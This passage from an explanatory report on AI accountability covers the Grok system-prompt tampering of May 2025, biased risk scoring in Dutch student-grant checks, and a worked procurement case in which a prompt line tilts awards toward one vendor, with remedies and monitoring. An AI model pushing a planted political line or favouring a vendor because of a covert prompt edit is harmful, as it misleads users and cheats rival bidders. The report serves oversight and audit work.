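The Grok incident of May 2025 left a similar gap. In the early hours of 14 May, somebody changed Grok's system prompt, and the chatbot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem stopped within hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI announced the next day that it had investigated and reversed an "unauthorized modification". According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the change directed Grok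 to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Bypassing a review suggests a deliberate act, but it doesn't show the motive. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February 2025. An xAI engineer said the employee responsible for that change had thought it would help.

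xAI acted quickly and named the component at fault, which an agency should also do. But it investigated itself. It didn't explain how someone without permission could change the prompt or why nobody noticed at first, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. A government agency would owe the public those answers, and someone outside the agency's management should check them.

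To establish that somebody intended to favour V, the inspector general would need evidence about people, such as:

- messages or drafts which show that the author knew only V would benefit, and wanted that
- payments, gifts or job offers from V, like the kickbacks in the Practice Fusion case
- test runs in which the author compared wordings by how often V won
- a false description of the change, or attempts to avoid review or delete records.

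Messages and payments are the strongest of these pieces of evidence. People also skip reviews because they are in a hurry, so a missing approval proves little on its own. If the tests had pointed to the model itself, the investigators would also need its training data and the developer's records of who chose that data.

The inspector general should also treat V and the tool's supplier separately. An engineer might favour V without V's knowledge, for example because he owns shares in V. The agency would need evidence that V took part before punishing V, but it can remove the line and compensate the rivals without determining the motive.

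### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch government has had to repair the results of biased selection on a much larger scale. Students there receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and some falsely claim to do so. From 2012, DUO, the agency that administers student grants, scored recipients using simple rules based on their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Staff then worked down from the highest scores, choosing whom to visit. About 26,800 students received a home visit, and DUO concluded that roughly a third of them had misused the grant.

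In June 2023, journalists reported that DUO was checking students with a migration background unusually often. The education minister immediately stopped the scoring and commissioned a study from the consulting firm PwC. The study found that students in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin had probably been checked more often than their risk profile justified. On 1 March 2024, the minister apologised for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others, even if nobody intends it.

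PwC had only neighbourhood data, so the research group Algorithm Audit repeated the analysis with national statistics on students' origins. The software had marked students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff had then selected them for home visits six times as often, which widened the disparity. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education, the study found no sign that individual officials had done this deliberately.

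In November 2024 the minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the scoring, for about 10,000 students. These included some who had cheated, because the ministry had no lawful way to tell who had been entitled to the grant. A court had just ruled in one case that evidence from a visit was unlawful because of how DUO had selected the student. The ministry set aside €61 million, including €14 million for administration.

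The Dutch Ministry of Education (2026) has since accepted liability for the harm students suffered. It will offer €500 to about 12,000 students who received a visit but no penalty. The 10,000 students DUO penalised can accept €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment. The scheme will cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration, and the ministry expects to finish in 2030.

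The reversal of all the penalties is a good precedent for cases that nobody can sort one by one, but PwC found that DUO and the ministry had received signs of possible bias between 2010 and 2022 and failed to act on them properly. One student who suspected that DUO had picked him because of his Turkish background complained in 2021, and DUO did nothing until a broadcaster called two years later, according to DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023). DUO had also run random checks in 2014 and 2017. When researchers finally analysed the results, they found that age and level of education predicted misuse too weakly to justify using them.

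Incomplete records made the remedy harder. The minister could send a personal apology to only about 5,000 students, because DUO could no longer use the others' data. DUO also lacks accurate records of up to 4,000 students visited in trials between 2009 and 2012, so those students have to come forward themselves. DUO is handling the claims itself, and some students doubt it will be objective. It had lost a quarter of the court cases over the checks, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. If the tilt is in a purchasing tool, someone outside the purchasing office should decide the claims.

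### How many of V's awards to reopen

By the end of September, V has won 45 of the month's 150 near-ties, and officials have followed the tool in all of them. Based on that one month's results, an estimated 15 of these wins are due to the tilt, with a 95% range of about 4 to 26.

The office could replay the 45 purchases without the faulty line. If V lost the same 15 every time, those would be the ones to reopen. If V lost about 15 each time but not the same ones, the office would know roughly how many awards the tilt decided but not which, and each of the 45 would have about a one in three chance of being among them. Reopening 20 at random would reach only six or seven of the affected awards, so the office would have to review all 45 to cover them all.

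Cancelling all 45 contracts would take away about 30 that V deserved, through no fault of its own. The Dutch ministry didn't have this problem, because it could repay students without taking anything from another student. Asking officials to choose again would also change too many awards. A fair reviewer choosing among five equally good bids would pick V only about nine times in 45, so about 36 awards would change hands, although the tilt decided only about 15.

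The office can instead divide the awards by value. Suppose five of V's wins are worth $530,000 each and 40 are worth $30,000 each. The five large contracts account for over two-thirds of the money, so they deserve individual attention. If V hasn't yet delivered on one, the office can rerun the competition among the tied bidders, including V. If it has, the office's lawyers can negotiate compensation with the losing bidders.

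For the 40 small contracts, a flat payment is more practical. If the four rivals for a contract were equally good, each had about a one in 12 chance (a third divided by four) of losing it because of the tilt. If the usual profit is 10%, or $3,000, a fair payment is $250 for each losing bid. The total for 160 losing bids is $40,000, which is probably less than the cost of investigating them one by one.

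Whether a court would accept this depends on local procurement law. A bidder with better evidence should be able to ask for an individual assessment. The agency should notify all bidders promptly, because deadlines for challenging an award are often short.

### Verifying the repair and restarting the chart

The tool's supplier removes the line and issues a new prompt. The AI officer tests it on July's near-ties, which were not used to find the cause, and the inspector general repeats the test on cases the supplier has never seen. Both should check every party on the watch list as well as V. A supplier in a hurry might add an instruction not to favour V, which could push V's share below 20% and favour a rival.

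The tool then ranks near-ties for another month while officials continue to decide them without seeing its recommendations. This produces about 150 new cases, enough for a better than 80% chance of detecting a tilt of the original size. If V's share is back to normal, officials can start using the tool's recommendations again.

When the month of testing begins, the AI officer restarts V's chart at 2.5, half its threshold. If the repair has left the full tilt in place, the chart should detect it after about 85 near-ties instead of 140. The near-ties from August and September go into the tests that every later update must pass, as OpenAI said it would do with sycophancy tests in its release process.
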